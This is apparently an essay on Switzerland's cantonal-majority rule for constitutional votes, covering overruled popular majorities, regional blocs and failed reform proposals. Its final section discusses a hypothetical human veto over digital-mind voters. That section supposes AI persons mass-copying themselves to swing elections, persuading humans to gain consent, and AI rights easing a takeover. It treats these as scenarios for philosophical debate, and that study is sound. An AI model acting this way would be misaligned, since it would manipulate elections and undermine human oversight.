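Lucerne still votes conservatively, but the historian Markus Furrer told Schuler that this now has little to do with the Sonderbund. The Catholic milieu broke up as people became less religious, he said, and from the 1990s the SVP's national conservatism came to dominate the right.

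Eight cantons rejected the constitution in 1848, and all but Ticino are still among the usual winners. These seven have 5.5 cantonal votes, almost half the number needed for a veto. Sager and Vatter put population growth since 1848 at nearly sevenfold in Basel-Stadt, sixfold in Geneva and fivefold in Zurich, while Appenzell Innerrhoden has almost as many inhabitants as it had then. Industrialisation and migration to the cities cut the old opponents' share of the popular vote but not their share of the cantonal vote, which does not depend on population. Linder and Vatter (2001) note in *Institutions and outcomes of Swiss federalism* that this is one reason the two majorities clash more often.

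The seven cantons of 1848 provide a large, reliable base for a veto, but they still need allies. Aargau, St Gallen and Lucerne, the three medium-sized cantons that Vatter identifies as steady partners, bring the total to 8.5 votes. Schaffhausen, Glarus and Appenzell Ausserrhoden bring it to 11. The last half vote needed for a veto has to come from a canton with a less predictable record, such as Thurgau or Graubünden.

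### Town and country

About three quarters of the Swiss live in cities and their suburbs, according to Sager and Vatter, who argue that city voters can lose in two ways. Rural voters may outvote them within their own canton, or, if they don't, the small cantons may outvote that canton. Sager and Vatter say that rural voters outvoted the cities in Bern in the 2013 vote on family policy. But Bühlmann, in *Ausbalancierung des Föderalismus*, lists Bern among the cantons on the losing side that year, which would mean that it voted yes, so one of the two accounts must be wrong.

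Lucerne has a similar division. The city and its suburbs have held more than half of the canton's people since 1960, but Furrer told Schuler that turnout is usually higher in the countryside. He added that former working-class suburbs such as Emmen and Kriens often vote with the city on social policy but not on immigration. A canton can therefore be mostly urban and still belong to the conservative bloc.

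Rural voters in a populous canton get no help from the rule unless they can outvote its cities. In 2020, 223,523 people in the canton of Zurich voted no, far more than the 125,974 in Uri, Schwyz, Obwalden, Nidwalden, Glarus, Zug, Schaffhausen and both Appenzells combined. But Zurich as a whole voted yes, so its no voters added nothing to the veto. Hans-Peter Schaub, who runs the Swissvotes database, told Schuler that people often forget these minorities within cantons.

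Some rural cantons also share an economic interest. The historian Jakob Tanner pointed out to Schuler that Zug, Glarus, Obwalden and Nidwalden compete for companies through low taxes, and that the 2020 initiative targeted the kind of multinational that settles there. In his view, these cantons were defending a privilege. This may partly explain why only 35.2% voted yes in Zug, but it does not fit the results in Geneva, a centre of commodity trading, and Basel-Stadt, home to two pharmaceutical giants, where more than 60% voted yes.

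### French and Italian speakers

French is the only official language in Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Jura. These four cantons have been on the losing side all five times a popular majority has been overruled since Jura became a canton. In the five earlier cases, Neuchâtel lost four times and Geneva three. Italian-speaking Ticino has lost in nine of the ten cases.

The cantonal count gives these voters slightly more weight than the popular vote does. Adding Fribourg and Valais, where most people speak French, and Ticino makes seven cantons, which hold 7 of the 23 cantonal votes (30%) and cast 27% of the valid ballots in 2020. But a veto takes 11.5 votes, so they are 4.5 short even if all seven agree. Including Bern and Graubünden, which have French- and Italian-speaking minorities, would bring the total only to 9, and most people in both cantons speak German.

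The 19 cantons on the German-speaking side, by contrast, hold 16 votes, enough to veto a proposal or to form a cantonal majority without any French- or Italian-speaking canton.

French speakers could not stop the September 2025 amendment on taxing second homes, because the six mainly French-speaking cantons and their ally Basel-Stadt have only 6.5 votes together. A language minority needs allies to block a change. French speakers found them in 1872, when Catholic and French-speaking cantons together resisted a centralising constitution (Linder and Mueller 2021, *Consensus Democracy*). Even then, the veto did not decide the outcome, because a narrow majority of voters also rejected the draft.

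French speakers do not always vote as a bloc. Mainly French-speaking Valais has won eight times out of ten, usually alongside the cantons of central Switzerland. The Swiss call the difference between the language regions the *Röstigraben*. DeFacto's *Dem Röstigraben auf der Spur* (2022) uses commune-level results from all federal votes since 1960 and distinguishes the language border from the differences in culture and political opinion people associate with it. According to research that Schaub and Bühlmann review in *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz* (2022), the depth of such divides depends on the subject of the vote and on how much politicians exploit them.

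The divide over Europe is deep. Conzett (2026) reported in September, in *Weshalb die Westschweiz über das Ständemehr entscheiden könnte*, that French-speaking Switzerland largely supports the new treaties with the EU. If parliament requires a double majority and the treaties win the popular vote but not a majority of cantons, most French-speaking cantons will probably be on the losing side for a sixth time.

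### Minorities without a canton

The rule protects some minorities only by accident, because they are spread across the country and could not form a majority in any canton. In 2009 an initiative to ban the building of minarets won 57.5% of the vote and 19.5 cantonal votes, so the need for a cantonal majority did not protect Muslims. In 1994 the rule even worked against a minority, when the cantons vetoed easier naturalisation for young foreigners, who could not vote.

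Vatter and Danaci (2010), in *Mehrheitstyrannei durch Volksentscheide*, studied how minorities fare in Swiss popular votes in general. They found that direct democracy does not reliably harm or protect minorities. The outcome depends largely on how well integrated a group is and whether voters see it as foreign. Counting votes by canton does not change those attitudes, since the same people vote in both counts.

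### What defenders say the rule is for

Defenders of the rule can accept most of this evidence, because they say its purpose is to protect small political communities, not every kind of minority. The political scientist Urs Bieri told Schuler that the most important minority in a federal state is the individual canton, and that the rule keeps the six largest cantons from permanently outvoting the others.

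The subjects of the ten votes partly support him. Nine of the ten measures would have given the Confederation new powers or a more secure income, and a canton that voted no was often defending its right to run its own affairs. The cantons that voted yes also lost less than it seems. After the vetoes on culture, education and childcare, Zurich and Geneva could still spend their own money on all three. The 2020 initiative was different because company liability is a matter of federal law, so a canton that wanted the new rule could not introduce it alone.

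These votes do not fit Bieri's picture of six large cantons imposing their will on the rest, however. Zurich and Aargau, both among the six, were on opposite sides every time, and each side included both large and small cantons. His second argument is that without the rule, half the voters plus one could change the constitution. The rule makes that harder for only some proposals. The 2014 initiative against mass immigration, for example, passed with 50.3% of the vote.

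Kurt Fluri and Piero Marchesi, members of parliament who defended the rule in June 2022, argued that small cantons still needed protection from populous ones and that ten vetoes since 1848 were too few to justify changing it, according to Schaub's *Qualifiziertes Ständemehr bei Doppelmehr-Abstimmungen* (2024). Marchesi represents Ticino, which has lost nine of those ten votes. But the rule could have a large effect even if vetoes are rare, because the prospect of a veto may change what parliament puts to the vote.

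### How the veto shapes what parliament proposes

If the drafters of an amendment expect the cantons to reject it, they may weaken or drop it, so no overruled majority appears in the statistics. Sager and Vatter believe the rule has most of its effect in this way. Linder and Vatter write that parliament is cautious about proposing new federal powers because it knows how hard it is to win over so many different cantons. Both claims are plausible, but neither pair of researchers supports them with a count of weakened or abandoned proposals.

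There is better evidence that campaigners plan around the veto. Marc Bühlmann and his team at Année Politique Suisse examined newspaper advertising on the initiative until ten days before the 2020 vote. Bühlmann told Schuler that opponents advertised heavily everywhere but markedly more in the small cantons, while supporters' advertisements showed no such pattern. Christoph Mäder, the president of economiesuisse, said his side had stepped up its efforts where it saw the best chance of success.

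Politicians also think about the hurdle early. Langer (2024), in *Taktische Debatten um das Ständemehr*, observed that the argument over a cantonal majority for new EU treaties had begun before the negotiations did, and that the requirement was by no means insurmountable. The early argument shows that people expected the rule to matter, but it doesn't show that Swiss negotiators asked for different terms because of it.

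Energy policy is the most detailed case. Linder and Mueller's *Swiss Democracy* (2021) recounts that after the veto of 1983, the amendment that passed in 1990 contained only a few moderate proposals. Here drafters did become more cautious, but only after a defeat. Voters themselves rejected further energy measures in 2000, so the cantons were not the only obstacle. According to *Swiss Democracy*, the Confederation needed almost 30 years to obtain a mandate, which still fell far short of the government's original hopes.

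The main difficulty is separating the effect of the cantonal majority from that of the popular one. Swiss governments consult parties, cantons and business groups at length before they send a bill to parliament, so that it can survive a vote. They do this even for ordinary laws, which need no majority of the cantons. Linder and Vatter report that almost a third of the 140 amendments that parliament proposed between 1848 and 1997 failed. Most voters had said yes in only seven of those more than 40 defeats, so drafters in those years had much more reason to fear the voters than the cantons alone.

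Linder and Vatter's comparison with the United States also suggests that making a constitution hard to amend does not by itself keep a central government small. The American constitution is hard to amend too, but the Supreme Court let the federal government extend its powers by reading the existing text broadly. Swiss governments instead asked for new powers through many modest amendments. The double majority probably encouraged them to keep each amendment modest, but it could do so only because they did not gain those powers through broad readings of the existing constitution.

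The need for a double majority has not always prevented large changes. In 2004 Switzerland radically changed how money is redistributed among the cantons and reassigned several public tasks, a reform that Mueller and Vatter examine in *Popular Consent to Cantonal (Dis)Empowerment*. It passed with 64.4% of the vote and 20.5 cantonal votes. Only Schwyz, Zug and Nidwalden, three of the cantons that have most often won through the veto, rejected it.

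## Keeping, reforming or abolishing the rule

Since 1975 the National Council (*Nationalrat*) has rejected six proposals to weaken the cantonal majority. Five of them came within months of a vote in which the cantons had overruled the people or nearly done so. The arguments have changed little, and both sides set out most of them in the debate of 7 October 1993, recorded in Nationalrat's *Qualifiziertes Ständemehr bei Doppelmehrabstimmungen* (1993).

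### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the rule argue first that the cantons are states. The committee majority in 1993 thought it only logical that an amendment transferring powers to the Confederation should need the consent of most cantons. On this view, the equality of cantons is a principle in its own right, alongside the equality of citizens. Jean-Michel Gros, a Liberal from Geneva, added that the victors of 1847 had promised the defeated cantons this protection, and he considered the promise still morally binding.

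Taken strictly, the argument supports a cantonal majority only for amendments that move powers away from the cantons. It does not justify a cantonal veto over company liability, which was already a federal matter. None of the six proposals limited the rule in this way, and doing so would have created a new problem, since someone would have to decide which amendments affect the cantons' powers.

Defenders also want basic changes to have support across the country. The committee argued that without the cantonal majority, the populous lowland cantons would outvote the mountain and border regions, which would gradually become estranged from the federal state. The rule forces campaigners to look for support in many places, but it does not guarantee support in every part of the country, since the German-speaking cantons can form a majority on their own.

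Finally, defenders point out that the veto can only block changes, not impose them. Hans Rudolf Nebiker of the SVP told the chamber that no lost vote was a national misfortune, because parliament could always return with a better version. He regarded occasional conflict between the two majorities as the purpose of the rule, because one of them would be unnecessary if they never differed.

Nebiker's first point holds better for parliament than for citizens, who would have to collect their signatures again. Keeping things as they are can also be a major decision. If the cantons had kept refusing to renew the federal taxes after 1970, the Confederation would have lost much of its income.

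### The case against it

Abolitionists object that everyone in Switzerland votes on the same text and lives with the same result, so a ballot should not count more because of where someone cast it. The Social Democrat Roger Nordmann told Blick (2020) that the rule might have been legitimate 172 years earlier but was now "an undemocratic lever" that systematically favoured backward positions. But his own proposal in parliament was more modest, and none of the six proposals would have abolished the rule.

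A second objection is that a minority satisfied with the status quo can govern by blocking every change. The Green member Leni Robert, who proposed the 1993 reform, argued that the real blocking minority was often far below half. She counted only the no voters in the cantons needed for a veto, and put them at 20% to 24% of all voters in recent conflicts. Vatter uses a similar method and arrives at less than 18% for the 1994 vote on naturalisation. These figures leave out the no voters in the other cantons. Counting them too, 47.2% of all voters said no in 1994.

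Franz Jaeger, who made the first of the six proposals in 1975, found it illogical to require a cantonal majority for amendments but not for federal laws, which can affect regional interests just as much. One answer is that an amendment, unlike a law, binds later parliaments. This answer is less convincing because Swiss citizens cannot propose ordinary federal laws and have to write even detailed rules into the constitution.

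Reformers who would keep some form of cantonal check usually cite population change, which since 1848 has widened the gap between the weight of a vote in Appenzell Innerrhoden and one in Zurich. Oscar Fritschi, who spoke for the committee majority in 1993, replied that these are the two most extreme cantons. The smallest share of the electorate that could in theory block an amendment was 10.5% in 1848, 11.2% in 1880 and 8.9% in 1980. By that measure, the balance among the cantons as a whole has shifted only slightly. Anyone who finds the present inequality unacceptable therefore has nearly as much reason to object to the original rule.

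Andreas Gross, a Social Democrat from Zurich, thought such figures missed the point, because a political order depends on people's willingness to accept its decisions. Robert warned of a crisis if the cantons alone defeated a treaty with Europe. Since she spoke, the cantons have overruled the people four times without causing a crisis, and the debate after the 2013 vote soon died down, according to Bühlmann and colleagues. But none of the four votes was about Europe, so her forecast remains untested.

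### Raising the bar for the cantons or letting the people override them

The reform that members of parliament have proposed most often would let the cantons stop a popular majority only if two thirds of the cantonal votes, meaning at least 15.5 of the 23, were against the measure. An amendment with a popular majority would then need just eight cantonal votes. Robert calculated that the smallest theoretical blocking minority would rise from 9% to 17.4% of the electorate.

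Another approach keeps the cantonal count but lets a large enough popular majority override it. Vatter and his colleague Fritz Sager suggested a threshold such as 55%. Blick lists a version with 52.5%.

The political scientist Wolf Linder has proposed a third rule, the "stronger majority", under which the larger percentage prevails when people and cantons disagree. If 53% of voters say yes and 52% of the cantonal votes are against, the measure passes.

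The table applies these rules to the ten overruled majorities.

| Vote | National yes share | Cantonal votes against | Two thirds needed to block | Override at 55% | Override at 52.5% | Stronger majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and measures, 1866 | 50.4% | 12.5 of 22 (56.8%) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Tenants and consumers, 1955 | 50.2% | 15 of 22 (68.2%) | fails | fails | fails | fails |
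| Federal finances, 1970 | 55.4% | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Education, 1973 | 52.8% | 11.5 of 22 (52.3%) | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Economic policy, 1975 | 52.8% | 11 of 22 (50.0%) | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Energy, 1983 | 50.9% | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Culture, 1994 | 51.0% | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
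| Naturalisation, 1994 | 52.8% | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Family policy, 2013 | 54.3% | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Responsible business, 2020 | 50.7% | 14.5 of 23 (63.0%) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Results changed | | | 9 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The two-thirds rule would have reversed every result except that of 1955. On this record it comes close to abolishing the veto, though its supporters call it an adjustment. In 2020 the eighth cantonal vote would have come from Zurich, where 52.8% said yes, more than in the country as a whole. If support had fallen equally in every canton, the initiative would have lost its popular majority before it lost that eighth vote.

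Fritschi complained that any new threshold would be arbitrary, and asked why the cantons should need two thirds rather than three fifths or three quarters. The choice would have made little difference for the cantonal threshold. Eight of the ten measures would have passed if blocking had required three fifths, and all ten if it had required three quarters. His complaint is stronger against a popular override, where lowering the threshold from 55% to 52.5% changes four more results.

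Sager and Vatter (2013), in *Diverse Reformideen*, point out that neither the 55% override nor Linder's rule would have let the family article pass. They also write that Linder's rule favours neither the people nor the cantons in advance. In practice, though, it would usually favour the cantons. Each canton's whole vote goes to one side, however close its result, so cantonal percentages tend to be further from 50% than popular ones.

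Applied to every disagreement between the people and the cantons, Linder's rule would also have passed the four measures of 1910, 1957, 2002 and 2016 that won a majority of cantons but lost the popular vote. In 2016, for example, 71.7% of the cantonal votes were in favour and 50.8% of voters were against. To avoid this, anyone copying the rule would have to limit it to measures that most voters have approved.

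All these calculations assume that people would have voted the same way under different rules. But under a 55% override, the opponents of the 2020 initiative would have had less reason to concentrate their advertising on the small cantons.

### Giving some cantons more votes

A group of students in Geneva suggested weighting the cantons by population. The ten smallest, each with less than 2% of the Swiss population, would have one vote each. Eight with 2% to 4% would have two, and the eight largest would have three, for a total of 50. The distinction between cantons and half-cantons would disappear. Zurich would still be under-represented. With the 2025 electorate, one voter in Appenzell Innerrhoden would have as much weight as 26 in Zurich.

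Under this rule, the 2020 initiative would have received 22 votes for and 28 against, so it would still have failed. The cantons that voted no included Aargau, St Gallen and Lucerne, which would each have had three votes. Ticino and Valais are close to the 4% line, but moving either across it would not change the outcome.

Vatter reports that he and Sager tested various reforms against the votes held between 1970 and 2005 and found that even small changes in the cantons' weights would have had large effects. This is plausible, because four of the six popular majorities overruled in those years fell short by one cantonal vote or less.

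Some proposals would give extra weight to particular groups. In 2010 the Social Democrat Hans-Jürg Fehr proposed making every city of more than 100,000 people a half-canton, arguing that urban Switzerland had outgrown its political influence (Année Politique Suisse's *Grosse Städte in den Ständerat*). Even if each of the six cities of that size had added half a vote for the 2020 initiative, it would still have failed by 11.5 cantonal votes to 14.5. If the cities' ballots had also stopped counting in their old cantons, the rest of Zurich might have voted no.

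Others have suggested giving more weight to the French- and Italian-speaking parts of the country. Even if the votes of all seven mainly French- or Italian-speaking cantons had counted double, the 2020 initiative would still have failed, with 14.5 cantonal votes for and 15.5 against, because Valais voted no.

Giving every half-canton a full vote would correct an obvious imbalance. Uri, with 35,900 inhabitants, has two seats in the Council of States, while Nidwalden, with 41,900, has only one, according to a proposal put to Bern's cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat. The cantonal count has the same imbalance. But correcting it would not generally help popular majorities. In 2020 five of the six half-cantons voted no, so giving them full votes would have made the result 9 to 17.

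All these reforms raise the question of what should entitle a canton to more influence. A commission report published by the Grosser Rat, the parliament of Basel-Stadt, rejects economic strength and payments into the financial equalisation system as reasons for more seats in the Council of States. Population is easier to justify, but Sager and Vatter object that most weighting models violate the equal treatment of the cantons, which they consider essential to Swiss federalism. The half-cantons are already an exception to that principle. Nebiker, from Basel-Landschaft, admitted that his canton's half vote was inappropriate but still defended one vote per canton as the simplest rule.

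Opponents also fear that weighted cantonal votes would lead to a weighted Council of States. Gros asked why, if Zurich's voters were to count three times as much as Uri's in the cantonal majority, its members of the Council should not also count three times as much. Parliament could change one without the other, but the fear had some basis. The Greens had raised the idea of abolishing the Council of States a few years earlier, and Nordmann later wanted to change both institutions together.

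### Six defeats in the National Council

| Proposal by | Content | Votes in the National Council, for to against |
|---|---|---|
| Franz Jaeger, 1975 | eight cantonal votes enough to pass | defeated by more than four to one |
| Leni Robert, 1993 | two thirds of cantonal votes needed to block | 52 to 99 (1993) |
| Andreas Gross, 1994 | more weight for population, method left open | 54 to 90 (1995) |
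| Hans-Jürg Fehr, 2002 | no cantonal majority needed after strong approval by the Council of States | 69 to 97 (2003) |
| Roger Nordmann, 2013 | cantonal majority and Council of States rebalanced | 58 to 113 (2014) |
| Green group, 2020 | two thirds of cantonal votes needed to block | 77 to 105 (2022) |

Jaeger submitted his proposal the day after the economic article failed on a tie. According to Robert, members at the time took the problem seriously but wanted to deal with it in a complete revision of the constitution. Fritschi disputed her account. The complete revision of 1999 kept the rule.

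The five later proposals failed at the first stage, when the chamber was deciding only whether a committee should draft a reform. Robert stressed that a yes would not commit anyone to her two-thirds rule. The FDP replied that it would, so Gross left the method open when he tried again a year later. His proposal also failed. In the debate recorded in the Nationalrat's *Neubestimmung des Ständemehrs* (1995), Fritschi argued that the double majority was a foundation one could either respect in full or discard. After that defeat, a movement called Renaissance Schweiz-Europa announced a popular initiative to give each canton one to three votes, but no such initiative has come to a vote.

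Fehr's proposal of 2002 would have dropped the cantonal majority whenever the Council of States had approved a measure by a large majority, such as two thirds. This would have helped parliament, since eight of the ten overruled measures had already passed the Council. Citizens would have gained much less, because the Council usually opposes popular initiatives.

Nordmann appealed to the language minorities. French-speaking Switzerland had about a quarter of the population but 17% of the seats in the Council of States. The committee answered that no canton had ever complained, that the system would need constant readjustment, and that conflicts were rare. Apart from the left and the Greens, only two Green Liberals and one member of the small Evangelical People's Party supported him.

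The Greens submitted their proposal the day after the 2020 vote. Balthasar Glättli, who presented it, said they wanted to adjust the cantonal majority, not abolish it. This time the Green Liberals backed the reform in committee. The full chamber rejected it, but 42% of members voting yes or no supported it, the best result of the six and up from 34% for Nordmann's.

Members from the populous cantons could have passed any of these proposals in the National Council by voting together, but many did not want to. Some of the rule's most determined defenders came from cantons that it puts at a disadvantage. Party and political outlook evidently mattered more to them than their canton's voting weight.

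### Could the cantons vote to weaken their own veto?

All these reforms would amend the constitution, so they would need a cantonal majority under the present rule. In 1993 Ruckstuhl, a Christian Democrat from St Gallen, called the proposal a dead end for this reason and suggested that parliament not bother drafting an amendment. Sager and Vatter also see little chance of success, since the cantons that benefit from the rule would have to help weaken it.

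How hard this would be depends on the reform. The Geneva students' model would give a larger share of the cantonal votes to the eight largest cantons and the two Basels, which together have nine votes today. If every canton voted to protect its own weight, the reform would lose by 9 votes to 14.

The two-thirds rule has better prospects, because the cantons would remain equal to one another. The 13 cantons that have usually won through the veto hold 11 votes, and the other 13 hold 12, just enough for a majority. A reform could pass without any of the regular winners, but only if all the others agreed. Four of those others (Basel-Landschaft, Solothurn, Graubünden and Thurgau) voted no on the 2020 initiative. If support for a reform were spread across the cantons as it was for that initiative, the reform would need about 55% of the national vote. Swiss amendments often win more than that, though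 seldom when the parties of the right and centre oppose them.

Cantons have also accepted some loss of influence before. In 1978 every canton accepted the creation of Jura, which reduced each full canton's share of the cantonal votes from one in 22 to one in 23. In 2003 every canton approved a new kind of popular initiative that would have let citizens seek changes in ordinary law, which needs no cantonal majority. Parliament found it too complicated to put into practice, and voters abolished it in 2009. A two-thirds rule would reduce the cantons' influence much more than either decision.

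The cantonal majority requirement thus makes reform unlikely but not impossible. So far, the cantons have not had to reject a reform, because no proposal has got past the National Council. Supporters could bypass parliament by putting the question to voters through a popular initiative. The 55% override would probably be the easiest reform to pass, since under it the usual winners would have lost only the 1970 vote on federal finances. For the same reason, supporters would gain little from collecting the 100,000 signatures an initiative needs.

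## The case for and against a human veto over digital majorities

No AI system has the right to vote in any country. The law generally treats AI systems as property, and *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Researchers also disagree about whether any existing system has interests of its own. The question of a human veto is therefore hypothetical, and it concerns digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and could have such interests. If some of them had moral standing and political rights, and came to far outnumber human voters, should humans have a veto like that of the Swiss cantons?

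Under a human veto, a measure would need a majority of all voters and a majority of human voters. Philosophers and lawyers who have written about votes for digital minds have mostly discussed other remedies, such as limits on copying, so most of the arguments for and against a human veto have to come from their work on related questions.

### Voters who can copy themselves

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked in *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and that building more hardware is profitable as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime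 as a human population does in several centuries. Digital minds would then be an enormous majority, and democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including over property rights and welfare payments.

Humans could lose a great deal under such a majority even if nobody wished them harm and the voters approved a rule that treats everyone alike. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. Digital minds would probably be much cheaper to keep alive than humans. As the number of digital minds grew, an equal payment would have to shrink, and it could fall below what a human needs to survive while still being enough for a digital mind.

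*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish between a single mind whose claims are stronger than any human's and a large number of minds whose ordinary claims add up. Only the number of minds matters for voting, because a citizen with more at stake still has one vote.

Easy copying also gives people a reason to manufacture voters. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft* (2026), imagines a rich AI person who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. Refusing them the vote seems unjust, since each is as mature as the original. He considers a waiting period, but eighteen years seems too long for minds that are adult from the start. Seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, would only delay the chaos for a few election cycles. Even if each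 AI person could make only one copy a year, the population could double every year and grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

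It may be impossible to say how many voters there are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that an AI system might split into identical copies, merge them again or return to a saved version of itself. One person, one vote works only if persons stay separate and officials can count them. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* similarly criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list for adapting the idea of universal human rights to a world in which its basic categories may no longer apply.

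### Political rights in recent work

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue directly for giving votes to some possible AI systems. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that people are full and equal members of society if they have a sense of justice and can form and pursue their own idea of a good life. They argue that neither ability requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system with both abilities would be entitled to full political rights even if it felt nothing. They don't think any present system qualifies, and they expect one to qualify only if its developers set out to give it these abilities. They also reject simply giving such systems the same set of rights and duties as humans, partly because the systems can be copied.

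*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imagined AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She lives under laws and economic rules but cannot vote, own property or sign contracts. The company that made her does not let her develop political views, to avoid angering any of its users. If her interests are like a human's, she has the same reason as a human to want a say in those laws and rules.

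Others would separate the vote from other rights. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons and can take apart. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages because this would make humans safer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for similar rights but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

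The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, opposes legal personhood for anything that people can manufacture and quickly copy. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, expects that AI systems with a vote would quickly outweigh all human voters. He opposes almost any rights for them because he thinks some would use their first rights to obtain more. His example is a proposal in Delaware for companies run entirely by AI. American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI in charge of one could too. A human veto would not prevent this, since the AI would spend the money on persuading human voters.

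No AI system has a serious claim to a vote yet, but according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median forecast was that 30% of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm.

### Arguments for a human veto

A veto would matter most where nobody could undo a mistake. If a digital majority took away humans' property or votes, humans could not vote to get them back. But a measure that humans blocked could return to the ballot, as most of the measures the Swiss cantons vetoed did, so blocking a good measure is usually less serious than allowing a disastrous one.

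This comparison holds only if waiting does little harm, which may not be true for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom think that minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. For a mind running a thousand times faster, even the three-year wait that followed one Swiss veto would feel like 3,000 years. Owners would also have an economic reason to replace old versions with new ones, so many digital minds might exist only briefly, and whole generations could pass before humans voted again.

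But speed also increases the danger to humans. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifetime. The difference in speed could therefore harm both sides, and a veto protects only humans.

The argument from manufactured electorates is that elections are meant to measure what voters want, which they cannot do if one side can produce the voters. Nobody can produce a million adult humans before an election, so a separate human count would be much harder to rig in this way. The argument does not depend on digital minds mattering less than humans.

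However, copies could outvote digital minds as well as humans, and a human veto would not always protect the digital minds. Suppose two groups of digital minds disagree about a measure that most humans are happy with. The group that makes more copies wins, and the human veto does not help the other group. A rule about copies and their votes would protect both groups as well as the humans. The human bloc might also be an unreliable safeguard. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AI systems could find humans easy to persuade, in which case a digital majority could obtain human consent without making extra copies.

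Humans could also claim priority because they were here first and built the institutions that digital minds would join. Shulman and Bostrom note that states treat their own citizens more generously than they treat foreigners who are poorer and no less deserving. If that is acceptable, a human community might be entitled to favour its own members.

Being first gives humans a better claim to keep what they already have than to control everyone's future laws, so it is hard to justify a permanent veto for one species on that basis. A human born in 2060 would share in the veto, but a digital mind that had worked alongside humans since 2050 would not. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if social ties justify the privilege, it should extend to AI systems that work as administrators, advisers or personal assistants, since people may be closer to them than to human strangers on the other side of the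 world.

### Arguments against it

If digital minds have interests as important as those of humans, it is hard to see why their votes should count for less. Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against discrimination, which together hold that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence. In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They answer that very different minds may deserve different treatment, and that some digital minds would differ more from one another than a human does from a cat. But this answer would not cover an emulation, a software version of a particular human brain that thinks and feels as a human does.

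Equal moral status does not always require equal political power. Bostrom and Shulman would allow the law to limit the power of illegally mass-produced copies of digital minds, to remove the incentive to make them. A defender of the veto could add that each digital mind would keep a full vote in the overall count.

That defence leaves out a difference from Switzerland, where every ballot counts towards both majorities. With a human bloc, a human's ballot would count towards both, but a digital mind's would count towards only one. Adding a separate digital bloc would formally restore the symmetry, but it would change little once nearly all voters were digital, because a measure would already need the support of about half the digital voters to win the overall vote. At that point each side would need the other's consent. While humans were still in the majority, the digital minds would be the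 ones who needed protection.

A veto also preserves whatever rules are in force when it begins. Suppose digital minds could vote but had no right to refuse work or deletion. Even if they made up 99% of the population, they could not change this without the consent of the humans who benefited from their labour. Humans would be judges in their own case, as Swiss men were when they alone decided whether women could vote in federal matters.

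Digital voters would also be judges in their own case if they voted on human property, so this objection counts against giving either side sole control. A narrower veto might meet part of the objection by letting the human bloc stop measures that took rights away from humans, but not measures that protected digital minds from abuse. But many measures would do both. A ban on unpaid digital labour would protect digital workers and might also cost humans most of their income, and somebody would have to decide which kind of measure it was.

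Digital minds might accept the veto gladly because humans had built them to accept it. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether it would be permissible to engineer minds that reliably support human privileges. They point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and that respect for humans could perhaps be one of them without causing inner conflict. But Bostrom and Shulman later warned that informed consent does not reliably protect AI systems, particularly when someone has engineered that consent. If the makers could have built the minds to agree to any terms at all, their agreement is no evidence that these terms are fair.

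Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. This counts against a human veto that nobody could ever remove, and equally against giving full votes to minds that anyone can copy, since humans could not easily take power back from the resulting majority. A veto with an expiry date would avoid the first mistake, but it might run out just as humans became a tiny minority.

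### Alternatives to a veto

Some writers would prefer not to create digital voters. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel advises against making AI systems that might or might not be persons, because any way of treating them risks a serious wrong. Hoel and Aguirre recommend designing AI systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. That recommendation would not satisfy Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who think a system could be a person without being conscious.

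Limits on copying would allow digital minds to exist but slow their population growth. Shulman and Bostrom test such limits by asking whether humans would accept them for themselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict how often people did so. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. If humans would accept these rules for themselves, similar rules for digital minds need not be discriminatory.

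Unlike a veto, a limit on copying would protect welfare budgets as well as elections. It would also require intrusive enforcement, because people could make copies in secret on their own computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor private hardware capable of running digital minds. And unless the limit stopped growth altogether, humans could still become a minority, only later.

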